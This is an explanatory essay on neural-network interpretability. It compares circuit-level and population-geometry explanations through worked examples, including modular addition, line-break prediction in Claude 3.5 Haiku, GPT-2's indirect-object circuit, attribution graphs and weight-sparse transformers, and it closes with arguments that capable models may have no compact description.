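Neuroscientists have a similar disagreement about the brain. David Barack and John Krakauer call the two sides Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian. The Sherringtonian view is named after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by tracing signals from one neuron to the next. It explains cognition in the same way, by what specific neurons do to their inputs and which other neurons they connect to. The Hopfieldian view is named after John Hopfield, whose networks settle into attractors. It treats the activity of a whole population of neurons as a point in a state space with one dimension for each neuron. An explanation describes the shape the points form, how activity moves through it, and how one space transforms into another.

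Barack and Krakauer accept that neurons and their connections produce all this. They think the wiring explains the state space, which in turn explains cognition. They compare this to explaining that a window broke because a ball hit it at a certain speed and the glass was brittle. The molecular structure of the glass explains why it was brittle, but an explanation of the broken window needn't start with molecules. Van Gelder's *Connectionism and Dynamical Explanation* (1991) had made a related point about car engines. One can explain an engine by its parts, or by how quantities such as temperature and revolutions per minute affect each other. Unlike a carburettor, these quantities aren't parts that can be taken out of the engine.

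One of Barack and Krakauer's examples is an experiment in which monkeys had to remember two pictures in order. Researchers recorded from neurons in the prefrontal cortex and estimated the dimensionality of the population's activity, which is the number of independent ways it could vary. Dimensionality was lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, but this difference disappeared when the researchers left out the neurons' non-linear responses to combinations of conditions. Dimensionality is a property of the population, so a list of what single neurons respond to would not have contained this explanation.

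They also argue that cognition in particular needs the Hopfieldian view because thoughts have content. If only single nodes carry content, then the thought "snow is white" needs either its own node or separate nodes for "snow", "is" and "white", in which case nothing represents the whole thought. Waving for help and waving hello would also each need a dedicated circuit, and the number of circuits would grow rapidly.

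This argument is weaker against circuits in transformers than against the reflex-like circuits Barack and Krakauer have in mind. An attention head can pass on a pattern spread over the whole residual stream, so a circuit doesn't have to give each node a meaning. They also say that the Hopfieldian description covers any system that the Sherringtonian one covers, and they count this in its favour. But if every network has a state space, saying that a particular network has one explains as little as saying that it is distributed, and only the specific shape of that space can help explain the network.

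The explanation of the exclusive-or network in terms of patterns across its hidden units still holds when the layer is recoded as *u* and *v*. The possible counts of active inputs, 0, 1 and 2, lie along a straight line, so no weighted sum of the inputs gives the right outputs. The hidden layer moves them to the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), which form a triangle, and a weighted sum of the hidden units can then give the right outputs. Recoding the layer stretches and turns the triangle, but the points still form a triangle, so a weighted sum still works.

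### Numbers as angles

Modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *p*, is a standard test case for explanations of this type. With *p* = 5, for example, 3 + 4 gives 2. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that first memorised its training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly, a delayed improvement called grokking. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) says there is strong evidence that the network performs "a completely understandable algorithm". *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the algorithm in the following steps.

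1. Turn *a* and *b* into the angles 2π*ka*/*p* and 2π*kb*/*p*, and represent each angle by its cosine and sine. The frequency *k* says how many times the numbers from 0 to *p* wrap around the circle, and the network uses a handful of different frequencies.
2. Find the cosine and sine of the summed angle with the school identities, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. Score each possible answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*), and add up the scores for the different frequencies.

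With *p* = 5 and *k* = 1, each increase of 1 adds 72 degrees. So 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288, and their sum, 504 degrees, wraps around to 144, the angle for 2. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a line and so gives 7 for 3 + 4.

| Answer *c* | Score for *k* = 1 | Score for *k* = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
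| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

One frequency gives the right answer the highest score, though the wrong answers 1 and 3 still score 0.31. With the second frequency added, every wrong answer scores −0.5. Additional frequencies matter more when *p* is larger. With *p* = 113 and *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so the network needs several frequencies to separate them clearly.

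None of this requires a unit for "3" or for "the answer is 2". *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical first-layer unit as a sum of two waves. Before its ReLU, the unit computes cos(2π*ka*/*p* + φ) + cos(2π*kb*/*p* + φ), where the shift φ differs from unit to unit. With *p* = 5, *k* = 1 and no shift, it gives −0.5 for 3 + 4, but also for 1 + 3, 2 + 4 and 1 + 2, whose answers are 4, 1 and 3. A second unit, shifted by a quarter turn, gives −1.54, 0.36, −0.36 and 1.54 for the same four sums, so the two units together distinguish sums that the first alone cannot.

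This is a much better explanation than "the knowledge is distributed". It applies to all the sums at once, so nobody has to go through all 12,769 entries in the addition table for *p* = 113. The formula also gives a score for each wrong answer, so we can predict which ones come close. We couldn't do that if we knew only that the network adds correctly. The solution also appears in more than one architecture. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that a network that generates images of the answer uses the same trigonometric identities.

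### Clocks and pizzas

However, more than one algorithm can produce the same scores. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues called the algorithm above the clock and reported that some networks use a different one, the pizza. The clock has to multiply cosines and sines, which is awkward for a network built from sums and ReLUs. The pizza starts by averaging the two points instead.

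The average of the points for 3 and 4 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 252 degrees and at a distance of 0.81 from the centre. The network then doubles the direction, and 504 degrees is again the angle for 2. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the resulting score as

|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first shrinks it by an amount that depends on how far apart the two numbers being added are. For *k* = 1, the pizza gives the answer 2 a score of 0.81 when the question is 3 + 4, but only 0.31 when it is 0 + 2. The clock gives it a score of 1 in both cases. Two networks could therefore answer every question correctly but have different patterns of scores, which would show that they work differently.

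Zhong and colleagues associated the clock with ordinary attention and the pizza with attention fixed at a constant value. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute this. They took a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the units by frequency and examined each group as a whole. In both networks, the activity formed a flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation. The activity in both was also strongest when *a* and *b* were close together, which was supposed to distinguish the pizza from the clock. After comparing 703 trained networks, they concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

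If they are right, the published account of the middle step was wrong for the network that made the algorithm famous. Both sides agree that the network represents numbers as angles, and the explanation of why it picks the right answer also still holds. The geometry can also leave a step unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* notes that Zhong and colleagues established the doubling by trying every possible input and recording the output. This shows that the MLP block doubles the angle, but not how.

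Finding the geometry can require choosing the right coordinates. Networks that learn modular multiplication seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies, and earlier work suggested that their algorithm was less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to the method of analysis and reports that the networks turn multiplication into addition. With *p* = 5, every number from 1 to 4 can be written as a power of 2. The first two powers are 2<sup>1</sup> = 2 and 2<sup>2</sup> = 4, and dividing by 5 leaves a remainder of 3 for 2<sup>3</sup> and 1 for 2<sup>4</sup>. To multiply 3 by 4, one can add their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5, wrap around after 4 to get 1, and read off 2<sup>1</sup> = 2. Arranging the numbers by exponent revealed a few clean frequencies in the networks.

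### How a language model counts characters

Small networks that do arithmetic are easy to study in this way. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) looks for geometry in one of Anthropic's commercial language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and studies how it predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. People can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only tokens, with no character counts. In one prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters, including its space and full stop, and the model correctly predicts a line break.

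The researchers averaged the residual stream over many texts for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The width of the line has a similar curve of its own. Certain attention heads compare the two by taking an inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. If the count and the width were each a point on a straight line, this would simply multiply one by the other, and the result would keep growing with no sign that the end was near. With curves, a head can rotate one against the other, so that a count of *i* lines up with a width slightly greater than *i*. The match is then strongest when only a few characters remain. (On a plain circle it would be the cosine of a difference between angles, as in modular addition.)

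A single head of this kind can't distinguish every number of remaining characters. One, for example, gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. Other heads rotate the curve by different amounts, and the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes all the cases. Later in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

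To test this, Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions that hold the count. The model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the activity for a count of 42 characters with the average activity for another count, they could change whether the model broke the line. They also noticed that some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks a position in listings of code changes. Inserting it into the prompt without making the line longer diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the line break. Of 180 two-character strings they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and most of the few that had a large effect were related to code.

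### When a shape explains something

A neat shape in the data can easily be irrelevant to what the network does. The counting curve has ripples, but Gurnee and colleagues also produced ripples in a simulation with no network. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, made near neighbours attract and all other pairs repel, and let the points settle. Any code that squeezes many ordered values into a few dimensions may have such ripples, even without a clever mechanism to produce them.

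Being able to read a quantity off the activations proves little about how the network represents or uses it. A straight-line fit predicted the character count with an *R*² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), but the model doesn't store the count along a straight line. Plaut and McClelland point out that the retina contains all the visual information people need to recognise an object, but can't recognise anything by itself.

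A geometric description becomes an explanation when it includes how later parts of the network use the shape, and when moving the activity along the shape changes the output as predicted. In the modular network, rotating the summed angle by 72 degrees should change the answer from 2 to 3. If the rotation caused random errors instead, we would know that the activity mattered, but not that the network was using it as an angle.

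Even a correct explanation can fail this test if the experiment is too narrow. Suppose the *p* = 5 network uses both frequencies from the table, and we turn only the first circle, by 72 degrees. The first circle now gives its highest score to 3, while the second still gives its highest score to 2. The summed scores are 1.31 for 2 and 0.19 for 3, so the answer is still 2, and we might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the first circle. We should instead turn the first circle by 72 degrees and the second by 144, which moves the whole row of sums along by one.

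The line-breaking study does well by this standard, because its interventions had specific effects and the "@@" test came from its account of how the heads work. The researchers also had the advantage of knowing which quantity to look for, but their first attempts, with probes and patching, went badly. They found the curves only after a close relative of a sparse autoencoder had broken the activity into features. For the parts of the task that depend on the meaning of words, they had features but no geometry. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* followed up the work in open models and again found features that respond to a range of positions, but the automatic labels for them often missed their role in counting.

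The study is also hard to reconcile with Barack and Krakauer's ranking of state spaces above wiring. The curve shows how the model represents the count, but to learn that the model compares the count with the line width, the researchers had to find particular attention heads and work out what their weights do to the curve.

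## The case for explaining behaviour by circuits

Researchers who study circuits want to know which parts of a network produce a behaviour, what each part computes and how the parts connect. If they succeed, they can answer Green's question about unit 123. A part belongs in the explanation because it does a particular job, and removing it should cause a particular failure.

### Curves, dogs and cars

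The approach began with image recognition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed that researchers study networks the way biologists study cells, by looking closely at small pieces instead of seeking a simple explanation of the whole. They made three claims:

1. Features are the basic building blocks of neural networks. Many are just single units, and people can understand what they respond to.
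2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. This is the claim of universality.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" calls its claims speculative. It models them on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

The main example comes from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. It has a family of units that detect curves, each at a different orientation. When researchers generated images to activate one of these units as strongly as possible, they got curves. When they rotated a picture of a curve, one unit gradually stopped responding and the next in the family became active. They could also see in the weights how the network builds such a unit. It has positive weights from simpler curve detectors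 in an earlier layer, at each point where a piece of the curve should be, and negative weights from detectors for the opposite orientation. Finally, they set all the weights by hand according to this account, and the handmade units behaved much like the trained ones.

An account would be unlikely to pass that last test by accident, because if it left out something important, the detector built from it wouldn't work. The claim that "the knowledge is distributed" can't be tested this way, because it gives no guidance on what any weight should be.

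Other units are harder to interpret. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible connections between meanings. InceptionV1 also has a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads this feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They hoped either to convert such networks into ones whose units each have a single meaning, or to train networks that don't mix features, and researchers have since tried both.

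"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) described its evidence for universality, the claim that different networks learn similar features and circuits, as anecdotal. Its authors had seen similar curve detectors in four image networks. The paper made a more careful case for studying circuits scientifically. It argued that reliable claims about a whole network's behaviour are very hard to make, whereas a claim about a small circuit is easy to check. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. The authors hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break down claims about a whole model into many such small claims, but they had barely begun to understand a single vision model.

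### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues looked for a circuit made of whole attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They studied a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" 99.3% of the time, and the average difference is 3.56. The researchers concluded that the model's heads together find the names, discard any that have occurred twice and output the one that remains. They sorted the heads involved into seven classes.

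| Heads | Active at | Attend mainly to | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | the second "John" | the first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | the second "John" | "went" | Send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | the final "to" | the second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
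| Name mover | the final "to" | "Mary" | Copy that name to the output |
| Negative name mover | the final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of that name |
| Backup name mover | the final "to" | varies | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

They found these heads by path patching, starting at the output and working backwards. For each head, they did the following.

1. Run the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", and save the head's output.
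2. Run the original sentence, but pass the saved output to one chosen receiver and the normal output to all other heads.
3. Measure how far the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" falls, averaged over many sentences.

With the logits as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching three of them, the name movers, sharply reduced the preference for "Mary". These heads attended mostly to "Mary", which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check this, the researchers used each head's weights to calculate its output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens in the output over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Two other heads lowered the logit of the name they attended to. Wang and colleagues guess that this limits the loss when the model is wrong.

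The researchers still had to explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key from each earlier position. It then copies over a third quantity, the value, mostly from the positions whose keys best match the query. The researchers therefore made the name movers' queries the receiver, and found four heads that mattered. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". So these "S-inhibition" heads normally turn attention away from the subject (S) of the sentence. They send two signals, one with the repeated name and one with the position where it first occurred, and the position has the greater effect.

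The final step was to find the heads that supply the S-inhibition heads' values. From the second "John", some of these heads attend to the first "John" and others to the word after it. Changing only the position signal in their output had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8%. At this point, the circuit mainly passes along the name's position rather than the name itself.

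The complete circuit has 26 heads. Since each is needed only at certain positions, the circuit uses 1.1% of the model's combinations of head and position. The researchers then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit still gave "Mary" a lead of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's margin.

Those averages preserve whatever the sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains why the model answers "Mary" instead of "John", but not why it answers with a name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a benchmark, reports that GPT-2 small got only 79.7% of prompts right, presumably because any other word counted as a mistake. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP blocks in place. The model can't do the task without the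 MLP blocks after the first layer, so they contribute something the circuit leaves out.

When the researchers removed all the name movers at once, the preference for "Mary" surprisingly fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Path patching had already shown that the name movers directly affect the output, although removing them would, on its own, have suggested that they hardly matter. Other researchers have since questioned what the 87% measures and whether other circuits would perform equally well, but IOI remains the standard example of a circuit in a language model.

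### Looking up what came next

Elhage and colleagues had already described induction heads in small transformers in 2021, before they turned up in this circuit. Suppose a text contains an unusual surname that the model splits into two tokens, "Zel" and "kova". A previous-token head in an earlier layer records at the position of "kova" that "Zel" came before it. When "Zel" appears again, an induction head attends to the position marked this way and raises the logit of "kova". This works for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so the heads are applying a rule rather than looking up common pairs.

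In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict later parts of a text better than earlier parts. They studied 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

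*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed the induction heads from three models and tested whether they could still learn artificial sequences from context. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion became much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

Researchers have also found other types of head that contribute to in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from function vector heads, which produce a representation of the task illustrated by a set of examples. The two types are correlated. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", whose outputs also act as function vectors. The account of the copying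 mechanism has held up well, but in-context learning as a whole probably depends on several kinds of head.

### From Dallas to Austin

A head that copies names in one sentence may do something unrelated in another. Researchers at Anthropic wanted more specific parts, so they went back to features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds a replacement model by swapping the MLP blocks for a network that is easier to interpret. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same model as in the line-breaking study.

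The stand-in is a type of transcoder. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, had used transcoders to trace circuits. MLP blocks make tracing difficult because a feature usually combines very many units, each with its own non-linear step. A transcoder learns to reproduce the output of the MLP blocks using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The one for Haiku has 30 million features, with on the order of a hundred active at each token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

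The replacement for a smaller test model matched the original's top prediction for the next token on only half of the prompts, though the researchers had left out the easiest ones. For any single prompt, they can make the replacement's output exactly match the original's by adding an error term for whatever the features miss and fixing the attention patterns at their original values. Because they built it to match, the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

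When the attention patterns are held fixed, the input to each feature is the sum of earlier features' activations, each multiplied by a weight, plus an error term. In an invented example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 from a "Texas" feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a feature that promotes capitals, 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 from a "Dallas" feature and −0.1 from the error term, for a total of 3.3. If the feature needs at least 1.5 to become active, turning off the "Texas" feature would leave 1.3, which is too little to activate it.

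An attribution graph maps these contributions from the prompt to the output. Researchers prune the weaker ones, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so researchers group related features by hand.

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph for this prompt has a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

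Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those that promote capitals, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features that promote capitals led to answers that weren't capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had only memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin", there would be no reason for this swap to produce the capital of California.

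The researchers chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of these interventions. That partly answers the worry that, with enough choices, they could make a description fit any result, although other researchers doubt that features always have the meanings their labels suggest. The choice of examples is a bigger problem. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present only successes. They add that even their successful explanations cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

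The method also takes the attention patterns as given. It can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why. In the IOI task, that would leave out the S-inhibition heads' main effect, which is to change where the name movers attend. Anthropic has since released its tools so that other researchers can make such graphs and improve the method.

### Training with few connections

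An attribution graph describes a second network, so some of what researchers find in it may come from that network rather than from the model they want to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) raise this concern in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, and add that a later extension by Kamath and colleagues made progress on attention patterns but did not usually produce simple attention circuits. To address the problem, Gao and colleagues trained a transformer to be easier to understand from the start.

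OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes models trained with nearly all their weights forced to zero. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. According to the paper, each unit then has a few dozen connections instead of thousands. Such a unit can't spread a concept over much of the residual stream.

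The exclusive-or network shows why this favours simpler circuits. Suppose the network has to send *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> to the output through two channels. Giving each its own channel takes four connections, two in and two out. Sending the mixtures *u* = *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> and *v* = *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub> takes six, four in and two out. Both versions give the same answers, but a limit on connections favours the first, which is also easier to interpret.

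Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with the rest of the network fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so its parts were necessary as well as sufficient.

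One task is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers had found single units tracking quotes and brackets in older networks a decade earlier, but Gao and colleagues could also show how the model uses such units. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one unit is active at an opening quotation mark of either type, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to the end of the string, where a positive signal favours a double mark and a negative one favours a single mark. The circuit's main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, so Gao and colleagues think someone could have understood the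 circuit without knowing the task in advance.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. For a network of a given size, fewer connections mean worse predictions. Making the network larger improves the trade-off, but the researchers struggled to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

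They therefore also tried to use sparse networks to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. For a string that opened with a double quotation mark, they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse network to its value for a single quotation mark, translated the change and applied it to the ordinary network. The ordinary network's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

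Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, extended this work by trying to interpret individual weights without first choosing a task. They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a sample of text this changed the model's predictions. They then used a language model to propose a rule for when the weight matters. One weight, for example, mattered around words such as "called" and "shouted".

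To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the model's average prediction error from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.001, while restoring it everywhere else lowers it only to 2.009. The rule then captures 90% of the weight's effect. A rule had to score at least 75% on average over new samples of text and apply to no more than half of the positions. Without the limit on positions, the rule "this weight always matters" would get a perfect score on both checks without describing what the weight does.

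About 15% of the non-zero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model had a rule that reliably passed, as did about 10% in a sparse model of children's stories that Drori built in 2026. In two ordinary models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. These rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it does. Green thought the answer for a typical unit would be "No reason in particular", but researchers can now give and test a reason for a minority of these non-zero weights.

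### Predictions that could have failed

Defenders of circuits argue that "name mover head" is more than a label because it comes with claims that could be false. If GPT-2 small had usually answered "John", its S-inhibition heads could not have had the effect that Wang and colleagues attributed to them, but "the knowledge is distributed" would have been just as true. Researchers can also use a circuit to predict how the model will behave on inputs they did not use to find it.

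Since the IOI circuit relies on detecting that a name has occurred twice, Wang and colleagues expected the model to make more mistakes if both names were repeated. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

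The prediction was right about the direction of the effect, but the explanation is incomplete. A procedure that discards every repeated name would discard both names here, and a random guess between them would be wrong half the time. The model did much better than that, so something else must help it tell the names apart. Wang and colleagues say that they don't fully understand what happens in these sentences, and that someone could have come up with the sentences without knowing the circuit.

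Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". They had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word, but the attribution graph led back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In a test that also promoted the word "green", changing the features affected the last word only if they did so at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

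Gao and colleagues made a more precise prediction from a circuit that determines whether a model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. The circuit marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far and produces two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Ten tokens into a list inside another list, there have been two opening brackets, so the average is 0.2 and the circuit correctly produces two closing brackets. In a simple list of the same length, the average is 0.1 and it correctly produces one.

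This way of counting brackets is unreliable, and it suggests two ways to make the model fail. Adding a two-token comment with a stray opening bracket before the simple list gives an average of 2/12, or about 0.17, so the model should wrongly output two brackets. If the nested list goes on for 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should wrongly output one. The threshold and lengths here are invented, but the researchers carried out both types of attack, and both worked on the complete model. In the second, the model's errors closely followed the activation of the channel that holds the average. That attack also worked on ordinary models of similar ability, even though the researchers had found the circuit in a sparse one.

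This is good evidence that circuits can explain something. Someone who knew only that the model closes lists correctly would have expected it to keep doing so. The circuit gave the researchers a reason to try longer lists and let them predict the mistake.

These successes all involve short, well-defined tasks. Lindsey and colleagues report that their most consistent finding was the complexity of the mechanisms, even for simple tasks. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

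## The case that large networks have no short internal explanation

Lillicrap and Kording argued in 2019 that any network able to do most of what people do would probably be hard or impossible to describe briefly, whether by its parts or by its patterns of activity. They recommended instead explaining how such networks learn. Gao and colleagues later warned that capable models may have no simple description.

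### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Lillicrap and Kording start from the short code that trains a network. People who understand this code can write variations on it and use them to solve new problems. Lillicrap and Kording say nobody has yet had this kind of understanding without a compact description, so they ask whether a trained network has one.

Some tasks have a short explanation. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. In Go, nobody knows a short method for judging how good a position is. Even if players considered only 100 moves at each of 800 turns, there would be 100<sup>800</sup> = 10<sup>1600</sup> possible games, and a rule that eliminated half of them would hardly help. Any short list of rules omits much that would help a player, and attempts to distil Go into instructional books have largely failed.

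Knowledge of ordinary things is just as hard to condense. Most adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. No general principle yields these facts, so a description of what someone knows about balloons has to list them. People know roughly 30,000 categories of object. Researchers have tried compressing networks that recognise everyday photographs, but they could not easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people couldn't understand the compressed networks.

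The argument has six steps.

1. To understand how a trained network works, people need a description compact enough to grasp.
2. The description must also work, in the sense that something built from it would perform about as well as the network.
3. A capable network gets most of its ability from details of the world, and most of those details don't compress.
4. A compact description would leave out most of these details, so it would not work.
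5. People therefore can't understand a capable network by describing what it contains after training.
6. Its architecture, its objective (the quantity that training tries to improve) and its learning rule do have compact descriptions, so researchers should explain those.

Lillicrap and Kording treat this as a conjecture. They allow that someone may eventually understand a network trained on photographs, or that only a superhuman AI could. For step 2, they would want a description from which programmers could write a strong Go program without training a network. Olah and colleagues met this standard for only one family of units, curve detectors, whose weights they set by hand.

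Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, offers a mathematical counterpart. He says that a program has a succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm much smaller than itself. He shows that the proportion of programs with one falls towards zero as programs get larger, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long programs. For example, there are 2<sup>1000</sup> programs of 1,000 bits, but fewer than 2<sup>501</sup> descriptions of 500 bits or less. If each description yields one program, fewer than one program in 2<sup>499</sup> has a description that short.

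Seiller concludes that we shouldn't expect a succinct algorithm for a generic setting of a network's weights. But training doesn't choose weights at random, and he leaves open whether trained networks have algorithms that researchers could recover. Also, in his count, each description matches only one program, while a good explanation can cover many. For instance, the counting rule for exclusive-or was true of both codings of the hidden layer.

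### Gases and weather

Physicists can learn most of what they want to know about a gas from a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, without following its atoms. Many neuroscientists hope for a similar description of the brain, at a level between single cells and behaviour. Lillicrap and Kording object that the atoms in a gas are identical and interchangeable and keep no long record of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth.

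Swapping two helium atoms in a gas changes nothing, but swapping two weights in a trained network will usually change its outputs. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a simplified description could be useful, for example to predict eye movements, but they deny that it could perform a task that depends on a complicated world.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in May 2025, argues that researchers who look for circuits are working at the wrong level. It describes large models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak, non-linear connections. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and psychologists rarely explain what someone did by adding up the contribution of every neuron.

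The commentary also argues that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind would have to compress an advanced model by a factor of a billion, since the model's weights take up terabytes and the explanation would take up perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If such compression were possible, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. Hinton made a similar point in 2018, when he said that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in a picture, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

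Compression also tends to lose rare and awkward cases, which much of a model's complexity exists to handle. According to AI Frontiers, this is especially serious for safety because the risks often lie in rare cases. For example, an explanation of how a model usually refuses dangerous requests may not cover a strangely worded request that gets through.

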